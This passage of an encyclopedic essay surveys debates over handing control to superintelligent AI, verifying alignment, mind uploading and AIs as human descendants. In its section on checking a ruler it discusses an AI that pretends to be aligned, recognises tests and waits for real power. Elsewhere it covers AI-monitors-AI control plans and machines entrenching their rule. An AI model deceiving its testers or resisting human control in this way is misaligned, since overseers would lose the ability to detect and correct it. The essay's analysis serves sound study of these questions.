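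Ord thinks of humanity's potential in terms of the futures still open to it. He suggests one simple measure, though he doesn't commit to it, which is the value of the best future still possible. A machine ruler certain to bring about a superb future would keep that value high, but one with a serious blind spot might not, because people who noticed its mistake couldn't correct it. Ord also warns that a society can be locked into a terrible form that its members approve of, so people's contentment under a machine ruler wouldn't prove that they were right to hand over control.

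Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right. The disagreement is over what self-government is worth. If it is only a means of getting good decisions, people lose nothing by handing control to a machine that decides better. If it is part of what makes a future good, the loss depends on how large a part. Someone who thinks self-government accounts for a fifth of a good future's value would call an otherwise perfect handover a serious loss but not a drastic one, while someone who puts it at nine-tenths would call the same outcome a catastrophe.

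### Government as a service

The blogger Scott Alexander defended handover in his October 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats government as a service that might be automated like any other. A person who wants honest courts and clean water may not mind whether a human official provides them. Alexander distinguishes five versions of handover, from limited rule to a godlike AI. The differences matter because many people would trust a machine to calculate their taxes but not to decide how the money is used.

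Teslo thinks Alexander favours the fifth version, which he titles "God". If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a more philosophical case in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that it is very important to give AIs most high-stakes decisions once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. He wants their values to change as they reflect on moral philosophy. In a conversation with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, he calls locking in today's human values a catastrophe on a cosmic scale. For example, an AI ruler with fixed values in 1700 might have enforced slavery for ever.

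Reflective values would also remove the safeguard that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman described, in which an institution compares every new version of a ruler with the original. If the ruler's values are supposed to change, the comparison can't show whether a change is moral progress or the start of a disaster. Adelstein would have to trust the machine's way of reasoning instead, even when it reached conclusions that people found appalling.

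Supporters also argue that better decisions by machines would save lives. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that they compare handing over control to adopting self-driving cars. Once statistics show that a car drives more safely than a person, it makes sense for people to drive less, and the same might be true of preventing disasters or curing disease. On this view, refusing to hand over control eventually becomes irrational or even unethical.

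The comparison works well for driving. Cars make millions of similar journeys, their crashes are easy to count, the passenger still chooses the destination, and a government can take a bad model off the road. A machine that ruled the planet would choose the goals itself, and there is only one planet to test it on. A machine also does not need to govern anyone to discover a cancer drug. The argument for handing over control is stronger when the benefit depends on power over people. For instance, a machine could not reliably prevent nuclear war without some authority over the armies.

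### Eleven years of preparation

Teslo calls the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. The project's forecasters published an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which predicted that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled *Plan A*, describes what its six authors would like to happen instead. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, estimated a 25 per cent chance of extinction if AIs take over.

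In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. According to AI Futures Project, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. Companies have to make all their AI research public, so dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also settle into "mutually assured compute destruction", a stand-off like the nuclear one except that the targets are computers.

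AI capabilities then rise slowly in several countries at once. Along the way, the parties mainly have to show one another that they are keeping to the deal. Open research lets every government see what the others are building, and verification lets them enforce limits. The delay also gives researchers about ten more years to learn how to align a superintelligence before anyone has to rely on one.

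In the scenario, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 per cent a year, and a dividend paid to every citizen makes the average person richer by about the same factor. The plan is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. One reader doubts that it is politically realistic, because a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would probably take over the AI companies instead of leaving dozens of them in private hands.

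The advantage of a gradual transfer over a sudden one is that people can learn from small steps before they take large ones. Suppose a city lets an AI run its water supply for five years, then its budget, then its police. Before each step, the citizens could demand evidence that the AI had done well so far and that they would still be able to dismiss it. But before the last step, they couldn't demand evidence that they would still be able to dismiss it, because a handover is complete only when nobody can. All their experience with the AI would come from the period when they could still dismiss it.

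### Consent

Teslo objects that even in the happy versions of this future, people would be well cared for but would no longer direct their civilisation. A vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent. If 90 per cent of eight billion people voted for a permanent machine ruler, 800 million would have refused, and everybody born later would live under a decision they had no say in and couldn't undo.

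Political philosophers have long asked when power is legitimate as well as when it is useful. John Rawls argued that a government's basic rules must be ones that all reasonable citizens could accept, for reasons they can understand. A superintelligence might have excellent reasons that no human could follow. People could still trust it, as patients trust a surgeon, but patients can refuse an operation, while people who had handed over control might be unable to refuse the superintelligence's decisions.

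Jack Despain Zhou (2026) makes a more personal case in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. He describes seeing AI prose in conference slides and emails until many people's voices had begun to sound like one. His daughter is about to be born, and he wants it on record that he does not consent to a machine writing humanity's future. He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills, with no single set of wishes to serve. He also argues that any permanent peace between those wills would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

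Someone who favours handover could reply that this is true of every parliament, and that a machine need only represent people better than politicians do. That is a good answer to the claim about perfect alignment, but not to the point about permanent losers. A party that loses an election has a reason to accept defeat because it can hope to win the next one. A minority that loses an argument under a ruler that can't be replaced may have lost it permanently.

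Zhou also hopes, partly as a joke at Alexander's expense, that a machine that read such objections might hand control back. An AI that cared about people's wishes and was free to arrange the world as it saw fit might well let them govern themselves. But their self-government would last only as long as the AI allowed it, much as people in Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia own land only while the AIs respect their titles.

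A poll suggests that most Americans would not consent to handing over control. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. The table gives the main results, with the questions as Teslo paraphrased them.

| View | Share of respondents |
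|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Only 20 per cent welcomed a world without work, and 15 per cent were unsure. With a sample this size, chance would usually move these figures by only about two percentage points. The wording could have a larger effect, because people were judging brief descriptions of a life that nobody has lived. Some might answer differently if an AI had just cured their mother. All the respondents came from one country, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population.

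These are good reasons not to treat the poll as a forecast of whether people would be happy under machine rule, but weaker reasons to dismiss it as evidence about consent, since people can refuse something they might have enjoyed. The 68 per cent who want humans to make all major decisions seem to reject even fairly mild versions of handover. At least 14 per cent of respondents reject a world run by superintelligent AI but stop short of wanting no superintelligent agents at all. Some of them presumably hope for superintelligence that people control.

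### Checking that a ruler is kind

Alexander's proposal depends on people becoming convinced that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo asks how they ever could. Tests help only if a misaligned AI might fail them. Suppose people begin 80 per cent sure that an AI is kind and 20 per cent sure that it is only pretending. If each test has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a pretender, and the AI passes 20 independent tests, they can be 97 per cent sure that it is kind. But if a pretender can recognise every test and so always passes, they remain 80 per cent sure however many tests the AI passes.

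A superintelligence would be unusually good at recognising tests. It would also know that real power was not yet at stake, so an AI that was only pretending to be trustworthy would have strong reason to wait. Matolcsi wanted to make an AI behave by exploiting its doubt about whether its world was real. The same doubt might make tests more informative, but only while people could build a convincing imitation of a world in which the AI had already taken control.

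A long track record would be no easier to get. For people to have a 90 per cent chance of keeping a ruler's protection for 10,000 years, the risk of losing it must stay below about 1 in 95,000 a year. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk is that low from the track record alone, they would need about 285,000 years without a failure. A million copies of the AI, each governing a simulated world, could build that record in under four months. But the copies would share the same hidden flaws, so their combined record might be little better evidence than a single copy's.

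People might judge an AI better by examining how it works inside than by watching what it does. If they could read its goals directly, it could no longer deceive them by behaving well. They would still need to know that they had read the goals correctly, that the goals would stay the same when the AI redesigned itself, and that the AI's concept of kindness matched their own.

Mistakes matter so much because a handover is irreversible. Suppose human rule is worth 60, a kind machine ruler 100 and a bad one nothing. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that the machine is kind expects 80 from handing over, which is better than keeping control for ever. But if waiting twenty years would reduce every outcome by 5 and reveal the truth, it would be better still:

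0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55 = 87

If people learned nothing in the twenty years, waiting would be worth only 75, and they should hand over control at once. The case for delay therefore depends on people using the time to develop tests that a pretender could not pass. It also depends on human rule staying safe in the meantime, which someone worried about nuclear war might doubt.

The Forethought conversation also considers whether people should be able to take control back. If they can, the machine is closer to a very powerful civil service than to a ruler. A reversible transfer is by far the safest kind, but it may not stay reversible. After forty years without making a decision, generals and judges could still have the legal right to dismiss the machine but no idea how to manage without it.

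### What the companies' leaders say

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly reject handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had to say so in November after Mills reported that many people at his company thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The report also cited earlier remarks by Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first, and had once sketched an economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. A 2023 slide described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

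Amodei replied on the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that speed and efficiency would no more justify rule by AI than they would autocracy. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei opposes letting AI govern but distinguishes this from letting it drive a car, design a drug or write software from start to finish. He favours more automation in many such cases, but would slow or stop it where it threatened severe job losses or let AIs build their successors with too little supervision.

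Axios stood by its original report after Amodei's denial, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public, and doubts that the slide ever had full corporate approval.

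Most of the quoted remarks are about particular jobs, and someone can want a machine to perform surgery without wanting it to rule. The remarks about weapons and the economy come closer to supporting a handover, because whoever controls armed force and the distribution of wealth controls much of a country. But none of the remarks Mills collected implies that people should be unable to reverse the arrangement. Amodei also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The remarks are therefore weak evidence that he wants a handover, though someone who agreed to all of them could end up handing over control gradually.

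Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, agreed. Some of the rivals had been speaking out against handover for weeks. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual one a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says there is a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety that it will happen, though not all of them think it would be good. But executives outside Anthropic have appeared divided in public, according to Mills. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, has repeated his prediction that superintelligence will make people "like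 pet Labradors", although he also supports technology that would boost human brains with computing power.

On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that human control is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability.

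They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower perplexity often goes with greater ability, but it doesn't measure a model's goals or how much power people have given it.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies would actually stop when they could not show adequate safeguards. But the limits are meant to evolve, and a limit that rises whenever a company is satisfied with its own evidence would not restrain anyone. Whether the limits work depends largely on whether anyone outside the companies could reject that evidence.

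### "Not a plan"

Mowshowitz also opposes handover and praises OpenAI's statement, but thinks opponents of handover have not faced the difficulty. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He argues that once a superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to give it more control, and that every other arrangement anyone has suggested looks worse or would soon fall apart.

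One alternative is for people to keep an obedient superintelligence and use it as a tool. *AI 2040* explains what is wrong with this if companies get there by racing. Even if the machines did exactly what they were told, a tiny group, or perhaps one person, would command the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Some of the options the machines offered their owners would amount to taking over the world. If the owners chose one of these, most people would be as powerless as under a machine ruler, and the human dictator might be less kind.

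Spreading the machines among many owners would avoid a single dictator, but competition would reward whoever delegated the most. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that organisations converge on giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal, because those that do so have been the most successful. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to cause gradual disempowerment. A society that began by rejecting handover could therefore still give up much of its control without ever voting to do so.

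The computer scientist Boaz Barak's more detailed proposal is to use trusted AIs to monitor other AIs, keep the trusted ones ahead, and hold the dangerous ones below the level at which they could threaten the world. Mowshowitz admires Barak's essay but notes that the plan requires a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce. The plan also assumes that the trusted AIs stay trustworthy as they become more capable than the people who rely on them.

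Mowshowitz's own alternative is not to build superintelligence at all. This has a stability problem too, because every country and company able to build it would have to hold back. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that one of them broke the ban, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. But a ban that failed after fifty years would still have given people fifty years to find something better, whereas a handover that went wrong might leave them no second chance.

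Mowshowitz's argument therefore gives people little reason to hand over control, though it is a good reason to avoid creating a situation in which they would have to choose. It is less useful to anyone who believes, like the engineer Teslo met, that nobody can now stop superintelligence. For that person, the options may be a machine ruler chosen with care, one chosen in a hurry, or one that nobody chose. *AI 2040* is partly an attempt to prove such people wrong about what governments could stop. Its approach and Mowshowitz's would both require the United States and China to first agree not to race.

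## Would uploaded or altered people count as human survivors?

Some people hope to avoid choosing between human and machine rule by becoming machines themselves. They might upload their minds, or alter their brains and bodies until they could keep up with a superintelligence. Whether humanity would then have survived involves three questions, which can have different answers for the same upload: whether each person lives through the change, whether the species *Homo sapiens* continues, and whether humanity continues in some wider sense, through its memories, attachments and values.

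Suppose a machine freezes the brain of a woman called Ines, slices it thinly, records the neurons and their connections, and runs a model of them on a computer. The slicing destroys the brain. The resulting program believes it is Ines, remembers her wedding and asks to speak to her brother. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this destructive uploading and says many people expect it to be the first kind of uploading to become feasible.

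### Is the upload Ines?

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this question mattered less than people think. He imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people woke up with the original's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because they are two people and the original was one. But if either half alone would have been enough for survival, it is hard to see why success with both should be as bad as death.

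Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, not identity. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer 2020) describes R as psychological connectedness and continuity "with any cause". Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering last summer, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. The upload has both relations to Ines. On Parfit's view, the upload may not strictly be Ines, but if it is conscious, she has lost nothing she had reason to care about.

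On the biological view, a person is a living organism, and Ines is dead. Eric Olson, in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, points out that scanning a brain copies information without moving any matter. Ines's sliced brain is still in the laboratory, and a scan could no more move her into a computer than a telegraph could send a stone or a dog.

Olson also imagines two societies that own a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The Austrians want to bring him back to life, while the British think he has suffered enough and want only a replica to question. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, so with uploading there seems to be no difference between moving a person and copying him.

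Parfit would say the difference is unimportant. Olson tests this with a case in which kidnappers scan your brain without harming it, create an upload, and let you choose whether they torture the upload or the person with your body. If uploading preserves everything that matters, you should be indifferent. Olson would much rather they tortured the upload, even if he were completely selfish, and most people would probably agree. The case seems less relevant to Ines, who has no surviving body to protect. But Parfit can't easily use that as a reply, because his own argument assumes that what matters between you and a future person doesn't depend on who else exists.

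The biological view also faces a difficult case. Suppose surgeons move your cerebrum, the part of the brain that thinks, into another body and keep your old body breathing. If you are an organism, you are still the unconscious body they left behind, yet most people would expect to wake up in the new one. This is a good reason to doubt that people are whole organisms, but it doesn't help Ines, because nobody moved her brain.

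Chalmers's case for uploading starts with a slower procedure. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain with silicon circuits that do the same job, then another 1 per cent each month, until after 100 months none of the original is left. Replacing 1 per cent doesn't seem to make him somebody else, and if he is the same person after each step, he is the same person at the end. The surgeons could also do the work in hours, minutes or seconds, and it is hard to say how fast they would have to go before it killed him. At the limit, they replace the whole brain at once, which is very close to what happened to Ines.

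Chalmers uses the same procedure to argue that the upload would be conscious. It seems unlikely that consciousness would vanish when a single neuron was replaced, or that it would fade while the man went on insisting that nothing had changed. But the circuits copy everything the old neurons did, so he would insist on this whether or not he still felt anything. His word is therefore no evidence, and the argument depends on how strange it would be for someone to be so wrong about their own experience.

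A critic can also say that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one remains the same ship, but a copy built in another dock is a different ship. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for people who believe that destructive uploading kills. He is fairly confident that he would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate before undergoing Ines's kind.

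Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being uploaded or rebuilt. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent leaned towards the view that a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt the body from new matter, and 31 per cent leaned towards the view that the person would die. When the survey's organisers asked about uploading in 2020, just over half answered that the person would die and just over a quarter that the person would survive.

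### Is the upload a member of the species?

Biologists most famously define a species as a group of populations whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. They also define it as a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants with a separate history. A lineage can split when two populations stop interbreeding and diverge. It can also change as a whole, so much over many generations that biologists give the later form a new name. In that case, no individual is the first member of the new species, because every child closely resembles its parents.

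Ines's upload doesn't easily fit either definition. It can't breed with anyone, and it didn't begin life as anyone's child. Bacteria don't fit the breeding definition either, because they reproduce by dividing, so biologists classify them largely by their genes and ancestry. Unlike a bacterium, which passes on its genes, the upload has no genes and inherited the wiring of one adult brain.

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker accepts that an upload in a robot body would probably lack biological features such as a human digestive system, but says people don't usually think such features matter to personal identity. They matter much more to whether something is an animal of a particular species. The human species normally continues as individual people die, but if everyone on Earth uploaded and nobody was born afterwards, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, even if every person had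 survived.

People who altered their genes would fit the definitions better. As long as they could have children with unaltered people, they would belong to the same species. If one group changed until it could no longer have children with the rest, the lineage would have split. If everybody changed together over thousands of years, *Homo sapiens* would have become a different species. Biologists call this pseudoextinction, because the old species is gone but its descendants are alive.

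### Hanson and Caplan on a world of copies

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulated minds, or ems, uploaded from a small, carefully chosen group of people. The economist Bryan Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib (2016) to rate several futures from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson, who took the scale to measure the value of the entire future, gave 2 to a future in which people carry on without AI until they die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of em. If biological humans then went extinct within a year, he would lower the 5 only to 4.9.

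By these figures, losing every biological human would cancel one-thirtieth of the gain from reaching the age of em. Caplan replied that this loss would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems would not make up for it. Hanson answered that a tenth of a point is a huge harm when the future as a whole is worth so much.

Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan disagree mainly about whether ems (emulated human brains) would feel anything. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious. Caplan, in *The Age of Em* on Bet On It, grants that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans would make sense if ems were conscious. But if ems only simulate feelings, Caplan argues in a post on Econlib, then preferring trillions of them to humanity could be the greatest moral mistake ever made. In that case, an upload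 isn't a survivor of any kind, even if it seems to care about the original person's family. Hanson finds it bizarre to make moral value depend on which atoms a mind is made of.

Even if ems are conscious, very few people would survive as ems. Suppose companies copy 1,000 people a billion times each. There would be a trillion minds, but almost none of today's eight billion people would be among them. If biological humans then died out, about a thousand people would have survived on Parfit's view and none on Olson's. Hanson could still say that humanity continued in the wider sense, because the ems would remember human childhoods and speak human languages, but they would preserve only the sort of people employers wanted to copy.

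One of Caplan's readers suggests a case without this selection, in which everybody wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, mentally unchanged and able to buy a cheap robot body. Anyone who thinks this would be much better than Hanson's world probably cares that particular people survive, not just that human minds exist.

### Counting the dead

These disagreements could change a takeover's death toll by billions. Suppose a machine that cares slightly about people destructively scans all eight billion and keeps them only as uploads. Three billion agreed beforehand, four billion weren't asked but would accept it on reflection, and one billion would never accept it.

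On Olson's view, eight billion people have died. Someone who agrees with Parfit and thinks the uploads are conscious would say that nobody has suffered anything as bad as death. By the rules in Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, only the one billion who would never accept being uploaded have died. He also doesn't call it extinction if people make an informed choice to turn themselves into "very inhuman beings".

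Greenblatt uses consent to decide whether somebody has survived, which is an odd test. If two people went through the same machine, he would count one as a survivor and the other as dead because of what each thought about it. The rule makes more sense as a measure of how many people have lost their lives by their own standards, and it lets him estimate a death toll without first solving the problem of personal identity. But it also means that a forecast of no deaths could be correct even if no living human bodies remained on the planet.

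### Transformed or displaced

Torres distinguishes two ways something else could replace *Homo sapiens*. People could transform themselves through enhancement and uploading, in which case the new rulers would be altered humans. Or AIs that were never human could displace people "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres complains that journalists write about people who want displacement and overlook the many in Silicon Valley who want transformation.

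Torres objects to both and doubts that either kind of ruler would keep ordinary people alive for long. Amodei has written that uploads might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, but Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out.

The distinction between uploaded people and machines that were never human matters a great deal to somebody who plans to upload, but much less to somebody who refuses. A farmer who loses her land to the new rulers may not care whether they were once human. Torres's objection is strongest on behalf of people like her. It is weaker against a transformation that everybody freely chose, because nobody would be pushed aside, although *Homo sapiens* would still end.

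### Could people keep their place by merging?

According to Torres, Altman argues that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Altman has also signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies before this happens.

A merger that kept the living brain would have a speed problem. Let *b* be the share of the thinking that the brain still does, and let the machine part think *s* times as fast. If each part has to wait for the other, the combination thinks faster than an unaided person by a factor of

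1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*)

Suppose the machine part is 10,000 times as fast as the brain, the figure Lovelock gave for his future machines. If the brain does a tenth of the thinking, the merged person is only about ten times as fast as before. Cutting the brain's share to a hundredth raises this to 99 times, which is still about a hundred times slower than a machine with no brain. Anyone competing on speed would keep reducing the brain's share. Chalmers thinks matching the machines would probably mean giving up the biological core entirely.

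A slow partner can still keep its place if it is in charge. Caplan points out that nobody pities the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars themselves. But their position depends on the law, and in Hanson's world ems live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over a human year would be about 40 per cent. This assumes around 100 generations a year:

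1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 39%

At that rate, people would have about an 8 per cent chance of keeping their property for five years. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he offered only a reasonable hope that ems might spare ordinary humans because they share laws, banks and friendships with them. He can say little about what would happen after the first year or two. So people who stayed biological might not be safe even under rulers who used to be human.

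If machines already controlled the planet, people would also need their permission to merge with them. A superintelligence would gain little by attaching itself to a human brain, and one that wanted to stay in power might block upgrades that could turn people into rivals. It would let people catch up only if it cared about them, in which case they would have less need to catch up. Merging would protect people more if it happened before machines took control.

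A fully uploaded person would no longer have a slow brain, but their mind would still be laid out like a human one, which may be an inefficient design for a computer. To keep up with AIs designed from scratch, Ines's upload might have to replace its memory, then its way of reasoning, then its motives. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign, as long as each version was psychologically continuous with the one before. But *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that if identity is only a matter of psychological patterns, supporters of radical enhancement need to explain why anyone should want to survive in this way. If each upgrade preserved 99 per cent of the remaining direct links to the original Ines, there would be no break in continuity, but after 300 upgrades only about 5 per cent of those links would remain.

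## Are the machines humanity's descendants or its conquerors?

Most AIs would never have been human beings, so they couldn't count as survivors in the way that Ines's upload might, but they could still be humanity's children. When parents die and their children take over the house, hardly anyone calls it a conquest. If machines stood in the same relation to people, a world without humans might look more like an ordinary change of generations than a defeat. That wouldn't settle whether the change was good, since people's children can turn out worse than strangers. But it would affect what people owe the machines, and perhaps what people could expect in return.

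### Mind children

The idea that intelligent machines are humanity's children became widely known through Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit through DNA and through culture, which they store in their heads, in libraries and increasingly in computers. Culture still needs living humans to keep it going, but Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass it from one generation of machines to the next without humans. He called this a new "genetic takeover", in which culture carried by machines would replace DNA. The phrase came from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had suggested that the first genes were patterns in clay crystals and that DNA later replaced them.

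Moravec wrote that the machines would leave the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", which makes them both children and usurpers. He didn't seem troubled by this. The novelist Brad Leithauser titled his 1989 *New Yorker* review of the book *No Loyalty to DNA*, after a remark Moravec once made about himself.

Leithauser doubted that much of human culture would survive being passed on to machines. They could keep every word of *Hamlet*, but people are moved by Hamlet's thoughts about death partly because they will die too. An immortal reader might make something extraordinary of the play but miss what people get from it. Moravec also hoped to include the thoughts of dolphins and elephants, and the DNA of the simplest organisms. His machines would then be heirs to all life on Earth, and humans would be only one of many ancestors.

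Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, took up Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), answering the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children." He saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them" because he expected people to replace their worn-out organs, and then parts of their brains, until they became machines.

This reasoning works much better for altered people than for machines built from scratch. An artificial heart doesn't make a woman related to a robot that also contains a pump. Minsky saw that building new minds raises questions that ordinary parents never face. He asked how many such children people should make, what the children should know, and who should decide what they are like, but he didn't answer these questions.

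Moravec was less sure which description fitted. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he says that humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on your point of view. He expects former humans and former companies in space to exchange so many designs that their origins become hard to tell apart. In the same talk, he has few qualms about keeping very superior machines on Earth in "disenfranchised bondage", an unusual way to treat descendants, though engineers would build the machines to enjoy it.

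The tradition continues in the AI industry. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told a table of AI workers that they belonged to the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

### Hanson's argument

Robin Hanson turned the metaphor into a literal claim. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and that people who fear them as they would fear invading aliens are making an evolutionary mistake. Together with what he has written elsewhere about changing human values, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

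1. AIs arise from human culture and will carry much of it.
2. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, including descendants very unlike themselves.
3. Future humans will also come to differ greatly from people alive today.
4. Therefore, people who fear AIs more than they fear future humans are just being partial to their own kind.

The first premise depends on an unusual definition of "genes". Hanson uses the word to mean whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants, and he thinks most of these have been in culture, not DNA, for at least the last ten thousand years. People want AIs that fit into their world, so they give the AIs human habits and institutions, such as laughter, friendship, music, markets and democracy. Those AIs will then tend to pass these on to the AIs they build.

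This broad notion of inheritance seems less strange when we compare how much information memory and DNA hold. Minsky cites Thomas Landauer's finding that people retain at most about two bits of new information per second. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that adds up to about three billion bits. A parent passes on about three billion letters of DNA, but only around one letter in a thousand differs between two people, so the distinctive part comes to a few million bits. By this crude count, a machine that learned even a hundredth of what one woman remembered would carry more information distinctive to her than her child's DNA does.

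But AI companies don't build their systems from one person's memories. If a company trains a model on ten trillion words and a prolific novelist wrote ten million of them, the novelist supplied one word in a million. Somebody who never wrote anything down supplied none, and a language that nobody recorded may leave no trace. On Hanson's definition, the machines would be much closer descendants of some people than of others.

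A machine can also learn about a culture without adopting its values. A historian can explain Aztec sacrifice without wanting to perform one, and a model trained on love letters can learn what lovers write without coming to share their feelings. Even if the machines did absorb human values, human history includes slavery and massacre as well as friendship and law. Conquest is one of the oldest human traditions, so machines could conquer the Earth by acting on values they learned from people.

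### What natural selection favours

The second premise fails if "genes" has its usual meaning. Biologists explain care for relatives with Hamilton's rule, which says that a gene for helping others tends to spread when

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Between full siblings, *r* is 1/2. A gene that led a woman to have one fewer child so that her sister could raise three more would tend to spread, because half of three is more than one. Between a person and an AI, *r* is zero, so no benefit to the AI can outweigh the offspring the person gives up.

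Cuckoos provide a rough natural analogy. A reed warbler may hatch a cuckoo's egg and feed the chick for weeks, often after the chick has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. Although the cuckoo owes its upbringing entirely to the warbler, selection has favoured warblers that recognise cuckoo eggs and throw them out.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blog post about cultural evolution, objects that Hanson treats several lines of inheritance as one. A human body carries separate lines, each with its own generations, and machines will probably inherit people's memes, the ideas and habits that spread from mind to mind, but not their DNA. If people resist being replaced by AIs, one line is responding to competition from another, which is not an evolutionary mistake.

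Hanson could answer that selection acts on culture as well as genes, so a joke or a legal principle that spreads into a billion machines has done very well in Darwinian terms. This is true, but it means that selection favours the machines in cultural inheritance and opposes them in genetic inheritance, and evolutionary theory provides no basis for choosing which to support.

People also don't usually base their choices on what natural selection favors. A man who wanted to spread his genes as widely as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they allowed. Hardly any men do this, and few people think the rest are living wrongly. The premise is therefore a poor guide to how people ought to feel about AIs, even where it correctly describes what spreads.

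Hanson also compares AIs to people who settle in space. He says it would be a mistake to ban all emigration from Earth out of fear that the settlers would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. His reason is that, before anyone has left, the future settlers are as much our descendants as the people who would stay. He allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's. In the case of AI, that exception covers nearly everybody, because anyone who hopes for grandchildren with bodies can expect them to be worse suited than AIs to a world of machine minds.

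### Would future people be strangers too?

Hanson's third premise is that the enormous changes in human values over the centuries came mostly from competition, accident and economic change, with little help from careful reflection. If that continues, people ten generations from now might hold values that we would find repellent. According to Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson now also warns that today's civilisation is losing its ability to adapt and will probably give way to one that adapts better.

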